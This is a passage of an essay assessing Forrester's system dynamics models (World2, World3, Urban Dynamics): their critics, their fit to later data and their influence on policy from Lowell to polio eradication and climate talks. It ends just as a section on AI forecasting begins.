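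Unlike many of the economists who attacked *The Limits to Growth*, he admitted this. He wrote that critics would be going too far if they claimed that decline was impossible, and that even a perfect price system could not prevent it if one of the lethal conditions held. Answering the question required measuring how fast technology improves and how far one input can replace another. As an example of the fourth condition, he supposed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would be catastrophic and that nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output. The world economy could then never grow to more than about a quarter above its size at the time. He added that nobody had shown those assumptions to be realistic.

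Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He built a tiny model of population and food that fluctuates chaotically for some parameter values, and suggested that a system as complicated as World3 would be even harder to understand. The warning was fair, but the million runs by Heath and colleagues did not support it, because most of their curves kept a similar shape. His criticism of the book's goal, a stable world with an industrial output of $350 per person a year, was stronger. The Meadows team had compared this to South Korea in 1990, and suggested that with less military spending and corruption it could support the material comforts of Europe. But South Korea's output per person was about $7,190 a year. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus estimated that this was still only about a tenth of the average income in rich countries. The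 model also has no variable for consumer goods.

### An opinion with equations?

Although the modellers denied that they were making predictions, they wrote in *The Limits to Growth* that without major change population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Potomac Associates, the research organisation that published the book, hired a public relations firm to promote it. Newspapers were reporting the results more than two and a half years before most scientists could check them. Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for RAND, that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

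Brian Hayes, a science writer, translated World3 line by line into JavaScript for an article in American Scientist. He agreed that exponential growth cannot last, but rebuilding the model did not increase his confidence in its forecasts, and he called it "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". It bothered him, among other things, that he kept finding places to add more detail and had no principle for deciding when to stop.

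Hayes compared World3 with climate models, which also contain stocks, flows and feedback and look decades ahead. Several hundred scientists have worked on climate models, in groups that check and compete with one another, and they use decades of carefully verified measurements. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two. Climate modellers can also rely on well-understood laws of physics, for which economics has no equivalent. Hayes noted that Forrester had advised Congress to slow investment and food production based on such a model, and thought such painful advice required a very high standard of proof.

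Forrester usually answered that lawmakers would otherwise rely on a worse model in their heads. That is a reason to consult a model, but it doesn't justify saying that growth "will certainly stop". Donella Meadows was later more careful, and drew a distinction that would have helped readers in 1972. In a passage that EncycloReader reproduces, she expressed great confidence in the model's basic conclusions, somewhat less in its feedback loops, and mixed confidence in its numbers.

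Forrester also challenged his critics to present a better model in the same detail, and several groups tried. Researchers at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina built a model that looked for ways to meet everyone's basic needs. They assumed this was possible within environmental limits, and concluded that it was if technology kept improving and societies became more equal. Their different starting point led to a different conclusion, much as the Sussex group would have expected.

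There were seven global models by the time *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) listed what they had in common. The modellers agreed that population and physical capital cannot grow for ever, and that there was no known physical reason why the world could not meet everyone's basic needs. No set of purely technical changes was enough to bring about a desirable future in any of the models, while changes to social, economic and political systems worked much better. This agreement carries some weight because some of the groups had set out to refute the others. But the modellers also agreed that social and political forces would do most to shape the future and were the part that their models represented worst. This matters because a model that leaves out most of the people who would resist social change makes such change look easier than it is.

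## How have the world models compared with fifty years of data?

World2 and World3 start in 1900, and the modellers adjusted them to fit the record up to 1970. Later data are a fairer test because the modellers could not have seen them. Nobody has deliberately stopped growth since 1970, so the natural runs to compare with these data are the baselines, which assume that people carry on much as before.

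### World2 and the golden age

In World2's baseline, the quality of life falls from the 1950s onward and population peaks in about 2020. The table compares 1970 with recent official figures. The population and life expectancy figures come from the United Nations, income from the World Bank, food from the Food and Agriculture Organization, and emissions from the International Energy Agency.

| | 1970 | Early 2020s |
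|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.7 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 56 years | 73 years |
| Average income, after inflation | 1 (for comparison) | a little over 2 |
| Food supply per person per day | about 2,400 kilocalories | nearly 3,000 kilocalories |
| Carbon dioxide from energy, per year | about 15 billion tonnes | nearly 38 billion tonnes |

Population did not peak in 2020, and the UN expects it to keep growing until the mid-2080s, when it would reach about 10.3 billion. Growth has slowed from about 2 percent a year in 1970 to less than 1 percent, mainly because families became smaller as most countries became richer. In World2, a higher living standard alone never slows population growth below its 1970 rate, so the data support Nordhaus on this point.

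Forrester's quality-of-life index is less favourable than the table. If income is a rough proxy for his material living standard, people have 2.2 times as many goods as in 1970. They also have a quarter more food, but the world is 2.2 times as crowded. If the carbon dioxide added to the air since 1900 represents pollution, there is four to five times as much of it. Forrester's curves convert these figures into multipliers of about 1.8 for goods, 1.2 for food, 0.5 for crowding and 0.95 for pollution. Their product is just over 1, so by his measure life is about as good as it was in 1970. World2 projected a steady decline because scarce resources would lower the living standard. The index penalises crowding heavily and omits life expectancy, which has risen by 17 years.

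### Turner's comparisons

World3 has had much more attention. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, compared three of its 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. Turner, then at Australia's national science agency, knew of no earlier study that had done this. He scaled most of the data to match the model in 1970, so he was testing how well World3 reproduced later changes.

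He compared the values in 2000 and how fast each variable was changing by then. He also calculated the typical gap over the whole period:

normalised deviation = √(average of the squared gaps between model and data) ÷ average of the data

He treated gaps of up to 20 percent in value and 50 percent in the rate of change as within the normal uncertainty of such figures. The table gives the model's error in 2000 as a percentage of the real value. The technology run includes recycling, pollution control, higher crop yields and birth control, and the stabilised run adds deliberate limits on growth.

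| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |

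The standard run did best. Over the whole period, only its death rate had a normalised deviation above 20 percent. Its perfect score on population was partly luck, since its birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out. Even so, simple extrapolation would have done worse. Extending the 1970 growth rate of 2 percent a year would have given a population of 6.7 billion in 2000, about a tenth too high.

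The other two runs fit the data less well mainly because they assume changes that nobody made, such as doubling the world's crop yields in 1975. Turner acknowledged that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model. His result is good evidence that the world did not adopt the *Limits to Growth* team's proposals, which most people already knew.

He had a better argument for the model itself. Its sectors all affect one another, so a serious mistake in one should spread and spoil the fit elsewhere. He concluded that the data gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse. The argument works for the sectors that were already interacting strongly by 2000. It is much weaker for those that matter only later, such as the effect of heavy pollution on health.

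Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the data to 2010 without recalculating the statistics. In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall in about 2015, and Turner suggested that the financial crisis of 2008 might be an early sign of this fall, because expensive oil had strained the economy. He admitted that the immediate cause of the crisis was excessive debt, which World3 leaves out. The economist John Quiggin (2015) was sceptical. In *Is global collapse imminent?*, a blog post first published in 2014, he called the date "a pretty big call", because 2015 was then less than four months away. Industrial output per person kept rising after 2015.

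On its web page for Turner's paper, the University of Melbourne said he had found the book's forecasts "accurate". Turner was more careful, writing that the agreement did not completely validate the model. Foresight Institute's *acolytes of neo malthusian apocalypticism*, an earlier reply to his 2008 study, repeated the claim that changing three parameters by 10 percent removes the collapse. Turner reran the model with those changes and found that they delayed the collapse.

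Turner also looked for evidence of the mechanism behind the collapse. In World3, extracting resources takes about 5 percent of capital until half of them are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 50 percent when 30 percent of the resources remain. Turner compared this with the energy return on investment, the energy a fuel yields divided by the energy spent getting it. Estimates for oil were between 10 and 20, which implies that extraction used 5 to 10 percent of the energy produced. That agrees with World3's figure for a half-used resource, but the curve has hardly begun to rise at that point, so the agreement confirms only the flat part and not the steep part on which the collapse depends.

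Turner tested what would happen if new techniques, such as those for extracting shale oil, kept costs low for longer. In that run, the collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper. World oil production has since set new records. This makes the later date more plausible than 2015, but it does not show that a collapse will happen.

### What counts as "resources" and "pollution"?

Statistical offices publish figures for the world's population, but not for "non-renewable resources remaining" or "persistent pollution". For those variables, a researcher has to choose a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one in the model.

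For resources, Turner assumed that metals would never run short and counted only energy. The result depends on how much energy was in the ground to begin with. Published estimates varied widely, so he used a low one of 60,000 exajoules, which leaves out most coal, and a high one of 150,000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). By 2000 people had used roughly 14,000. If the low estimate is right, 76 percent of the original energy was left, which is fairly close to the standard run. If the high one is right, 91 percent was left, and the data closely match the technology run, in which resources are practically unlimited.

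Pollution is harder still to compare with data. In World3, it means substances that spread around the globe, last for decades and harm both people and crops. Turner found few suitable records and used the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900. By 2000 this had reached 2.7 times its 1970 value, while pollution in the standard run had slightly more than tripled.

In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020) compared pollution in the 2004 version of World3 with two proxies, carbon dioxide and discarded plastic. The model's pollution was 59 percent higher than the carbon dioxide record and 20 percent lower than the plastic record, so the model looks too pessimistic or too optimistic depending on the proxy.

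Even if World3's pollution curve matched the carbon dioxide record perfectly, the model could still be badly wrong about the damage pollution does. In the model, pollution at 40 times its 1970 level shortens lives by only about 10 percent. On Turner's measure, that level corresponds to more than 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times today's concentration. Climate scientists expect severe harm at much lower concentrations. Branderhorst therefore thought that pollution in World3 did too little harm to represent climate change.

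Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) concluded that the available data could not easily test the assumptions about resources and pollution, so they compared the growing parts of the model with data instead. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves out resources and pollution, which end growth in most of the runs.

### Different futures with the same past

Three mining towns each produce 1 unit of metal in their first year. Each town's output grows by 4 percent a year until half its ore is gone, then falls by 5 percent a year as mining gets harder. The first town has enough ore for 200 units, the second has enough for 400, and the third never runs short.

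| Year | Ore for 200 units | Ore for 400 units | Unlimited ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| 80 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 23.0 |

In year 40, an economist with perfect records of output could not tell the towns apart. A model of the first town would fit the third town's records exactly, but its forecast for the third town would be badly wrong. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, because several explanations fit the data equally well. More years of growth would not help much until one of the towns reached its turning point. The economist needs to know how much ore is underground, and researchers have to estimate the same quantity when they test World3.

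Branderhorst faced this problem in her Harvard master's thesis, which Turner supervised. She published it as a journal article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. She expected the standard run to fit best, as Turner had found. She compared four runs of the 2004 version with data on ten variables, and the data ended between 2013 and 2018. Turner had not used two of the variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which measures the land needed to support what people consume and to absorb their waste. She used his measures and limits, and counted how often each run came closest to the data, including ties.

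| Run | How it ends | Variables on which it fitted best | Error in population | Error in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse as resources run down | 4 | −6% | −3% |
| Doubled resources | Collapse caused by pollution | 6 | −5% | −1% |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline | 7 | −5% | 0% |
| Stabilised world | No decline | 3 | −11% | 0% |

No run met Branderhorst's limits for two of the variables. The technology run ranked first by only one variable, and that margin depended on judgement. Neither of the two leading runs met her limit for the rate of change of industrial output, but she counted both as meeting it because they came close. The two runs are nearly indistinguishable before 2020, though one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. Branderhorst warned that a few more years of data could reverse their ranking.

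She still concluded that growth would probably halt within about three decades, because it does so in both of the leading runs. But industrial growth ends in all four runs, so her comparison could not have pointed to growth continuing. To test whether growth will end, she would have needed to include a model in which it continues and see whether that model fit the data better.

Puzzlingly, she gives the standard run and the run with doubled resources the same curve for resources remaining, reasoning that both start at 1 in 1900. But if two worlds consume the same amount, the fraction remaining falls half as fast in the one that started with twice the resources. The curves should have separated, and the resource data might then have helped to tell the runs apart.

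In a less noticed part of the thesis, Branderhorst repeated the test with the 1972 version of World3, which produced the original forecast of trouble. The standard run's remaining resources were now 27 to 45 percent below the real figures, depending on the proxy, and it was using them up two to five times as fast as the real world. Turner had found a gap of 5 to 25 percent in 2000, so the gap has widened in the variable whose depletion causes this run to collapse. The 2004 version, which the modellers had revised with later data, did much better.

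### Moving the peak

Unlike Turner and Branderhorst, who left World3's parameters unchanged, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted them to fit modern data in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. According to Guliyeva and colleagues, Nebel's team varied 35 parameters of the 2004 version and compared the results with eight data sets, repeating the process until the fit stopped improving much.

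The new run still overshoots and collapses. Most variables reach higher peaks, a few years later than before. The parameters that changed most, relative to their old values, were the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect, and the time it takes to develop land for cities and industry.

The change in the delay affects pollution most. According to Andrew Curry's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (Resilience, 2025), pollution today is much lower in the recalibrated run than in the standard run, but it climbs higher and does not peak until the end of the century. Industrial output stays close to its original path. Nebel and colleagues place the turning point between 2024 and 2030, and attribute it to resource depletion rather than pollution. Guliyeva and colleagues instead describe a collapse fifty years later than in the standard run. That could describe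 the shift in pollution, which peaked in about 2035 in the 1974 report, but it does not agree with Nebel and colleagues' dates for industry.

A better fit is not a new test of the model, because the researchers chose the parameters to produce it. It also cannot settle the researchers' main question, since several combinations of 35 parameters may fit the same growth equally well and lead to different peaks. The delay before pollution takes effect is especially hard to estimate because, according to the model, pollution did little harm in the decades the data cover.

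The dates are more useful because they are close enough to check. If industrial output per person falls for several years before 2030, without a war or a financial crisis to explain it, that will be stronger evidence for the model than any fit to the years of growth. If it is still rising in the mid-2030s, even the recalibrated run will have failed. Checking this will require broad measures of industrial output. A newsletter post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, adds motor-vehicle production to the recalibrated curve for industrial output, but vehicle production can fall because people keep their cars longer, even while factories make more of everything else.

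Nebel and colleagues also warn that the connections between variables in World3 describe a growing world and may change in a shrinking one. The 1972 team gave a similar warning. Both teams therefore have the least confidence in the long decline after the peak, which is the most alarming part of their graphs.

### Adding data centres to World3

Guliyeva and colleagues added data centres to the 2004 version of World3 to test whether the model can show the effects of computing. In the existing model, pollution comes from industry and agriculture, and they made AI a third source.

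Their calculation starts with the share of the world's industrial output that goes to AI. They convert this spending into pollution using two coefficients, one for the carbon released in building and running data centres and one for the toxicity of discarded electronics. Both coefficients fall over time to a fixed minimum as equipment becomes more efficient. The researchers add the result to the other two flows into the stock of pollution and change nothing else. They then run the model from 1900 to 2100 with and without AI.

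| Year | Extra pollution with AI | Extra ecological footprint with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2040 | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| 2060 | 21.7% | 7.1% |
| 2080 | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| 2100 | 45.4% | 10.7% |

With AI, pollution peaks later and 4 percent higher than in the baseline. In 2100 it is 45 percent above the baseline, but the baseline has been falling for decades by then, so a modest amount of extra pollution makes a large percentage difference.

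Guliyeva and colleagues had expected the extra source to raise pollution, and treated the result as confirmation that World3 is a workable tool for the purpose. But adding an inflow to a stock and leaving everything else alone will almost always increase the stock. The experiment shows that the software can run with an AI variable, but not that the amounts are right or that the model's response to them is realistic. Because the experiment builds on the standard run, its later figures also describe data centres in a world whose industry has already collapsed.

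The researchers call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. Estimates of AI's environmental impact differ so much that any of their coefficients could change tenfold, and they took some from industry reports or worked backwards from published totals. They did not resolve two software warnings about agriculture, though they thought the effect was tiny. World3 also treats the planet as one place, so it cannot show a region where data centres compete with farms for water.

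The most serious omission by Guliyeva and colleagues is that AI affects only pollution in their version of World3. They deliberately left out its possible benefits until someone proves them. AI cannot make factories more productive or less wasteful, and it uses no extra land or minerals. Faster industrial growth would deplete World3's resources sooner, while greater efficiency would make them last longer. Guliyeva and colleagues think these missing effects could matter at least as much as pollution, and they propose giving AI its own sector, with stocks of computing capacity and critical materials.

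## Has system dynamics changed any policies?

Forrester wanted people to judge a model against whatever a decision-maker would otherwise use, so the method's record in real decisions matters as much as its fit to data. That record is hard to assess because most accounts of successful uses come from the people who built the models, and an official who praises a simulation may have chosen the same policy without it.

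### How *Urban Dynamics* explains a city's decline

*An Answer From the Computer* (Frazier, 1971), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, described the nine stocks in Forrester's model of a city. There are three ages of business, three grades of housing and three classes of people (managers, workers with some skill, and the "underemployed", who have no job or only unskilled or part-time work). As housing ages, it moves down the grades. Housing built for managers passes to workers after about 30 years, and to the underemployed about 50 years after that.

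The simulated city grows for about a century, until it runs out of land. Nobody can then build without demolishing something, and most buildings are still too new to be worth demolishing. As they age, business premises hold fewer jobs, while houses become cheaper and more crowded. In a balancing loop, the cheap housing attracts people who need work until jobs are so scarce and living conditions so poor that the city no longer attracts anyone. A reinforcing loop makes matters worse, because a poorer population needs more public spending, the higher taxes that pay for it discourage new businesses, and fewer new businesses mean fewer jobs.

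Forrester then tested four kinds of programme on the declining city, each over 50 years:

| Programme | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Public jobs, or transport to jobs outside the city | Many more newcomers, higher taxes, less new business |
| Training | Costs the city nothing and gives skills to 5% of the underemployed each year | Slightly more new business, but newcomers absorb nearly all the benefit |
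| Financial aid | Outside money for schools, health care and welfare | 8% more underemployed people, 9% more of them for each job, higher local taxes |
| Low-cost housing | Outside money to house 5% of the underemployed each year, though shortages of land and labour halve this | Less land for business, a shrinking tax base, more demand for cheap housing |

Forrester judged low-cost housing the most damaging policy, because it uses land that could hold jobs and attracts people who need them. He proposed removing 5 percent of the poorest housing each year and giving the land to new industry. The resulting housing shortage would hold back newcomers while the number of jobs grew.

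### What the critics said

William Patterson, an engineer and management consultant, objected to the model's structure in *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, published in *Reason*. Every variable in the model belongs to a feedback loop, which he compared to modelling a heated building without the thermostat setting. A visitor who opens a window near the thermostat will find that the building gets hotter, and conclude that it cannot be controlled. Patterson argued that the resistance to policy Forrester found was a property of his model, and not necessarily of cities. This is slightly overstated, because the simulated city does respond to demolition. But Forrester had assumed rather than measured the relationships that make the other programmes fail.

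The Harvard economist John Kain thought Forrester exaggerated how far cheap housing attracts migrants. Most of the model's conclusions depend on this attraction, because the newcomers cancel out the benefits.

Even if Forrester was right about migration, his argument is weaker against national programmes than against local ones. His model city sits in a limitless environment that never changes, so a training scheme makes the city more attractive relative to everywhere else. If every city ran the same scheme, it would give nobody a reason to move. Forrester told Congress that urban programmes could succeed only if they raised the quality of life in the country as a whole, but a model of one city cannot show whether they do. The model also treats the arrival of poor people as a harm, although a family that leaves a worse place for a declining city may be better off even as the city's averages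 fall.

Other critics questioned the model's values. Gregory Ingram complained that Forrester never stated his criteria for judging a programme. In *Erratum*, a correction to their 1971 essay on the model, Averch and Levine restated their complaint that each city would pursue a laissez-faire policy favouring business, while national programmes shrank to education. *A Systemic Shift*, an article on Forrester's influence on architecture and planning, points out that the model allows demolition only of the poorest people's housing, and that Forrester cited no literature to support his assumptions.

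The same article argues that by omitting the suburbs Forrester avoided the subject of racial integration, since most users of job training and low-income housing were people of colour living in city centres. The suburb that his group later added to the model does not resolve this problem, because the theory assumes that people can move freely. In the 1960s, landlords, estate agents and lenders kept many black families out of the suburbs to which jobs were moving.

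A New York city official from Harlem told Forrester at a management course that a theory that ignored race ignored the urban problem. After a few more hours of discussion, the official changed his mind and showed Forrester a report he was carrying on the housing that owners were abandoning in every borough. Forrester said there was more housing than the local economy could support, which did not mean that everyone was well housed. The story shows that the model could persuade a hostile expert, but it does not show that his change of mind was justified.

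### What later housing research supports

The best support for Forrester's mechanism comes from Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko's *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (2005). The two economists argued that cities shrink slowly because houses outlast the jobs they were built for. Houses in a declining city become cheap, and the combination of cheap housing and few jobs attracts people with little education. This is very close to Forrester's account of old housing.

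The evidence is much less favourable to Forrester's view of new low-cost housing. In *Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?*, Rebecca Diamond and Tim McQuade (2019) studied American apartment buildings financed with a federal tax credit for low-income housing. In poor neighbourhoods, house prices near the new buildings rose by about 6.5 percent and crime fell. Prices fell by about 2.5 percent in richer neighbourhoods with few minority residents. The depressed areas that concerned Forrester improved, although the study measured effects on nearby streets, so a city could still lose land for jobs.

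Demolition has had some good results, though perhaps not for Forrester's reasons. Eric Chyn's *Moved to Opportunity* (2018) followed children whose families had to leave public housing that Chicago demolished in the 1990s. As adults, they were 9 percent more likely to have a job than children from similar buildings that stayed up, and they earned 16 percent more. But the families received vouchers to rent elsewhere, so they still had cheap housing. In Forrester's plan, the benefit comes from new industry on the cleared land.

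### From the model to real towns

In October 1972 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group about $210,000 to test the model and apply it to Lowell, a Massachusetts mill town with 12 percent unemployment. Alfeld recalls in *Urban dynamics*, his 1995 memoir of the work, that HUD's advisory committee would not accept any relationship without published data behind it, and so rejected nearly everything. When the modellers asked for alternative hypotheses to test, HUD replied, correctly, that a failure to correct a hypothesis was not evidence for it, but the committee's position left the city without a model. HUD never extended the contract.

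Lowell's politicians liked the model better. The town had almost no land for new industry, and the model made them value what they had. A defence contractor had put its factory there up for sale, and the town used it as a temporary high school for a year. The school board then refused to buy it at a bargain price, arguing that the town needed jobs more than cheap classrooms. Six months later the computer company Wang bought it and brought in 1,000 jobs. Alfeld concedes that nobody could separate the model's influence from everything else that affected Lowell. Many New England towns gained from the computer boom of those years, and Wang went bankrupt in 1992. According to *A Systemic Shift*, protests had already stopped a plan to clear slum housing for a highway and shops, and some residents suspected the MIT project of reviving it.

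The model's logic fits later events best in Concord, the wealthy suburb where Forrester lived. Alfeld built simple models with two stocks for a group of residents who wanted to stop the town growing. The models suggested that only a housing shortage would keep people out. The town bought building plots along its scenic roads and limited the expansion of its utilities. Its population rose only from 15,000 in 1970 to 16,500 in 1990, while the price of a three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to more than $300,000. Alfeld observed that only newcomers paid that price. Other rich suburbs have restricted building without a model, so Concord might have done the same. The case also supports the critics' worry about values, because a theory meant to help the urban poor became an argument for keeping out anyone who was not rich.

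Alfeld later became planning director of Marlborough, another Massachusetts town, and won support for a plan based on the theory without mentioning it. In Florida, a property developer used Alfeld's models to argue that the state should not require it to build so much affordable housing at the start of a new town. The developer got its building permits, but it had a financial interest in what the models showed.

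The evidence of national influence is weaker. *A Systemic Shift* credits *Urban Dynamics* with helping to turn American opinion against social housing. President Nixon froze new federal housing subsidies in January 1973, but HUD's reviewers were attacking the model at the time, and St Louis had already begun to demolish its Pruitt-Igoe towers. The book's ideas reached far more people through the game SimCity, which sold millions of copies after 1989. According to Bunk's *Model Metropolis*, Will Wright used Forrester's theories to simulate the game's cities. One player told the Los Angeles Times that SimCity had made him "a total Republican".

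### *The Limits to Growth* and the search for a law

*The Limits to Growth* sold several million copies in 30 languages and became a rallying point for environmentalists, according to strategy+business. Sicco Mansholt, who became president of the European Commission in 1972, drew on the MIT study to propose that Europe stop pursuing economic growth, but his colleagues did not take up the idea. Forrester told InfiniteMIT about a man in Iowa who ran for Congress because of the book, won, and arranged for a couple in each community of his district to lead discussions about the long term. Forrester thought the man had resigned after three or four years because of Lyme disease. The description fits Berkley Bedell, but he served for twelve years.

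It is much harder to find a law that the book brought about. The United States passed its Clean Air Act and its law on environmental impact assessments before the book appeared. President Carter ordered *The Global 2000 Report*, a study of the world's future published in 1980, but the Reagan administration ignored it.

The strongest candidate is China's one-child policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has argued that Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, learned of European work inspired by the Club of Rome during a trip abroad in 1978. He then used control theory to project China's population a century ahead, and the alarming results helped persuade the leadership to adopt the policy in 1980. Other scholars reply that the leaders had already decided to cut births sharply. Song's projections were not system dynamics, since they had no feedback loops through which prosperity or schooling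 could change how many children people wanted. That omission mattered because Chinese families had already become much smaller during the 1970s. If Greenhalgh is right, the most consequential policy linked to the world models was coercive and rested on a cruder model.

Forrester told InfiniteMIT that high school students in Portland, Oregon, who were simulating China's population policies, began exchanging emails with a fairly senior Chinese official. Forrester said that when their simulations showed decades with an unusually high share of old people, the official told them, in effect, to go away because he did not dare to know that.

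### Polio

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted polio eradication as their goal in 1988. By 2006 the campaign was late and expensive, polio was still endemic in four countries, and some prominent experts wanted to settle for controlling it. *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*, published by Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens in the Lancet in 2007, argued against that change. Richardson (2013), in *System Dynamics Applications with Impact*, credited the two with persuading the WHO to switch from containing polio outbreaks to eradicating the disease, which cannot be quite right because eradication was already the goal.

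Their model includes a loop that runs through the budget. Vaccination reduces the number of cases, so each further case prevented costs more and the spending starts to look extravagant. If funders cut it, unvaccinated children accumulate until there is an outbreak, and the money has to come back. The researchers found that this wavering led to higher total costs and many more cases than a steady effort. They also worked out what control would involve in low-income countries over 20 years:

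| Control policy | Cost over 20 years | Paralysed people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vaccination only | More than $3.5 billion | About 200,000 |
| Enough vaccination to keep cases low | About $10 billion | About 1,500 |

In the model, eradicating polio would lead to fewer cases and lower total costs than controlling it, even if completing eradication took several billion dollars more, as long as it was technically possible. The model could not show whether eradication was possible. Nearly two decades after the study, wild polio was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. India, whose endemic areas the researchers had modelled, recorded its last case of wild polio in 2011 after intensive vaccination.

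The WHO kept its goal, and the analysis probably helped, though donors had other reasons to continue a campaign in which they had already invested billions. The case had advantages that city planning lacks. Epidemiologists understand how infections spread, one organisation was already in charge, and nobody had to reverse a policy. Forrester thought that persuasion could shift an existing policy slightly. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens later wrote that playing down the modelling and concentrating on the policy questions had been critical to getting decision-makers to use it.

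### Climate negotiations

C-ROADS is a climate simulator developed by the non-profit Climate Interactive, John Sterman's group at MIT and the software company Ventana Systems. The user enters future emissions for countries or groups of countries. The model adds them to the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, subtracts what land and oceans absorb, and calculates the temperature. It runs in about a second on a laptop, whereas the largest climate models need supercomputers. It is meant to correct the common belief that the stock of greenhouse gas falls as soon as emissions do.

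Around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen summit, analysts at the US State Department used C-ROADS to add up countries' emissions pledges. The total fell far short of what was needed to limit warming to 2°C. Other research groups also found a gap, so the negotiators would have known about it without C-ROADS, but they could not have tested new pledges as quickly.

Before the 2015 Paris summit, Climate Interactive estimated that countries' pledges would lead to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Other groups estimated 2.7°C. Most of the difference arose because Climate Interactive counted only what countries had promised, mostly up to 2030, while the others assumed that countries would keep cutting emissions afterwards. Both figures are scenario results, not forecasts.

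En-ROADS, a companion model, simulates the world as a whole and lets users adjust policies such as carbon prices, energy subsidies and tree planting. Sterman and his colleagues have demonstrated it to dozens of members of the US Congress, and the bank HSBC has used it to train staff. It is free online, and Climate Interactive was still running public sessions with it in 2025. A high carbon price is one of the most powerful options in the model, but Congress has never passed a national carbon price.

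Researchers have measured the effect on users more carefully than the effect on laws. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 people in eight countries before and after a game in which they played climate negotiators and tested their offers in C-ROADS. Afterwards the players knew more, felt more urgency and were keener to act. The gains were as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets as among other players, which is unusual for a message about climate change. But the study had no control group, and it measured stated intentions rather than actions, immediately after an absorbing game.

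### Why so few decisions change

Forrester believed that no leader can reverse a major policy without public support, and his experience with companies reinforced this belief. He would spend four or five years persuading top managers to accept a new policy, and by then they had retired, been dismissed or died. Other clients accepted his recommendations but returned to their old habits under the pressure of daily work. Companies also have only a short period in which to change, because managers see no need for it while the company is successful and have no time once it is failing.

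Learning the method takes effort too. Forrester needed three to five hours to explain the conclusions of *Urban Dynamics* to an audience. Alfeld thought the HUD committee had neither the time nor the inclination to study the model, which ran on a mainframe the members could not use themselves. The planners in Florida made better use of his later models, which they could run on desktop computers. People can use En-ROADS within minutes, but a user who moves the controls without studying the equations has to trust whoever wrote them.

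The record is incomplete because some companies keep their use of system dynamics secret. A system dynamics specialist invited Forrester to lunch at a large European company in Paris, then apologised that he could not even say the company was interested in the subject. A consultant told him that another corporation used the method for almost all its top policies, but would not name the corporation. Forrester took such secrecy as a sign of success. But companies also hide their failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these stories.

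A few commercial cases have become public. One simulation led MasterCard to introduce cards issued jointly with other organisations, and correctly predicted that Visa would match them within a year. Another helped the shipbuilder Ingalls recover money from the US Navy, which Ingalls blamed for huge cost overruns. The model tracked work that seemed finished but contained undiscovered mistakes and would have to be redone. The modellers simulated the project with and without the Navy's delays and design changes to estimate what the disruption had cost. The Navy paid $447 million in 1978, and Kenneth Cooper, one of the modellers, credited the simulation with at least $200 million of it. A shipyard, like an epidemic, has a structure that people know fairly well, and Ingalls had a clear question and a strong reason to pay for an answer.

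Forrester wanted to remedy public ignorance by starting with children, who have less to unlearn. His old mentor Gordon Brown lent simulation software to Frank Draper, a biology teacher, for a weekend. Draper had planned to use it once or twice a term, but it became part of every class, and he finished the syllabus with a third of the term to spare. Other teachers had kindergarten children look for stocks and flows around them, or had teenagers model how a drug builds up in the body. Forrester also described pupils who testified before town councils and made more sense than the adults.

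Forrester admitted that no school he knew of taught system dynamics continuously from kindergarten to the final year. Peter Senge, a former colleague whose book *The Fifth Discipline* sold two million copies, grew impatient with the plan to teach it in schools and taught managers to discuss feedback without simulating it. Senge compared this to teaching first aid as well as training doctors. He reached far more people, but with the kind of systems thinking that Forrester distrusted. Forrester's evidence for the schools programme consists mainly of stories about enthusiastic teachers and pupils, which give little indication of how those pupils would vote or govern as adults.

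## How do AI forecasters model the future, and what do they leave out?

Forrester's plan to teach simulation in every school made little progress, but simulations of the future now get close attention in the debate about AI. Some forecasters extend a measured trend. Others simulate AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. A third group starts from the economics of growth and models machines taking over people's tasks. Much of this work builds on two reports for the foundation Open Philanthropy, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2023.

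### Extending a trend

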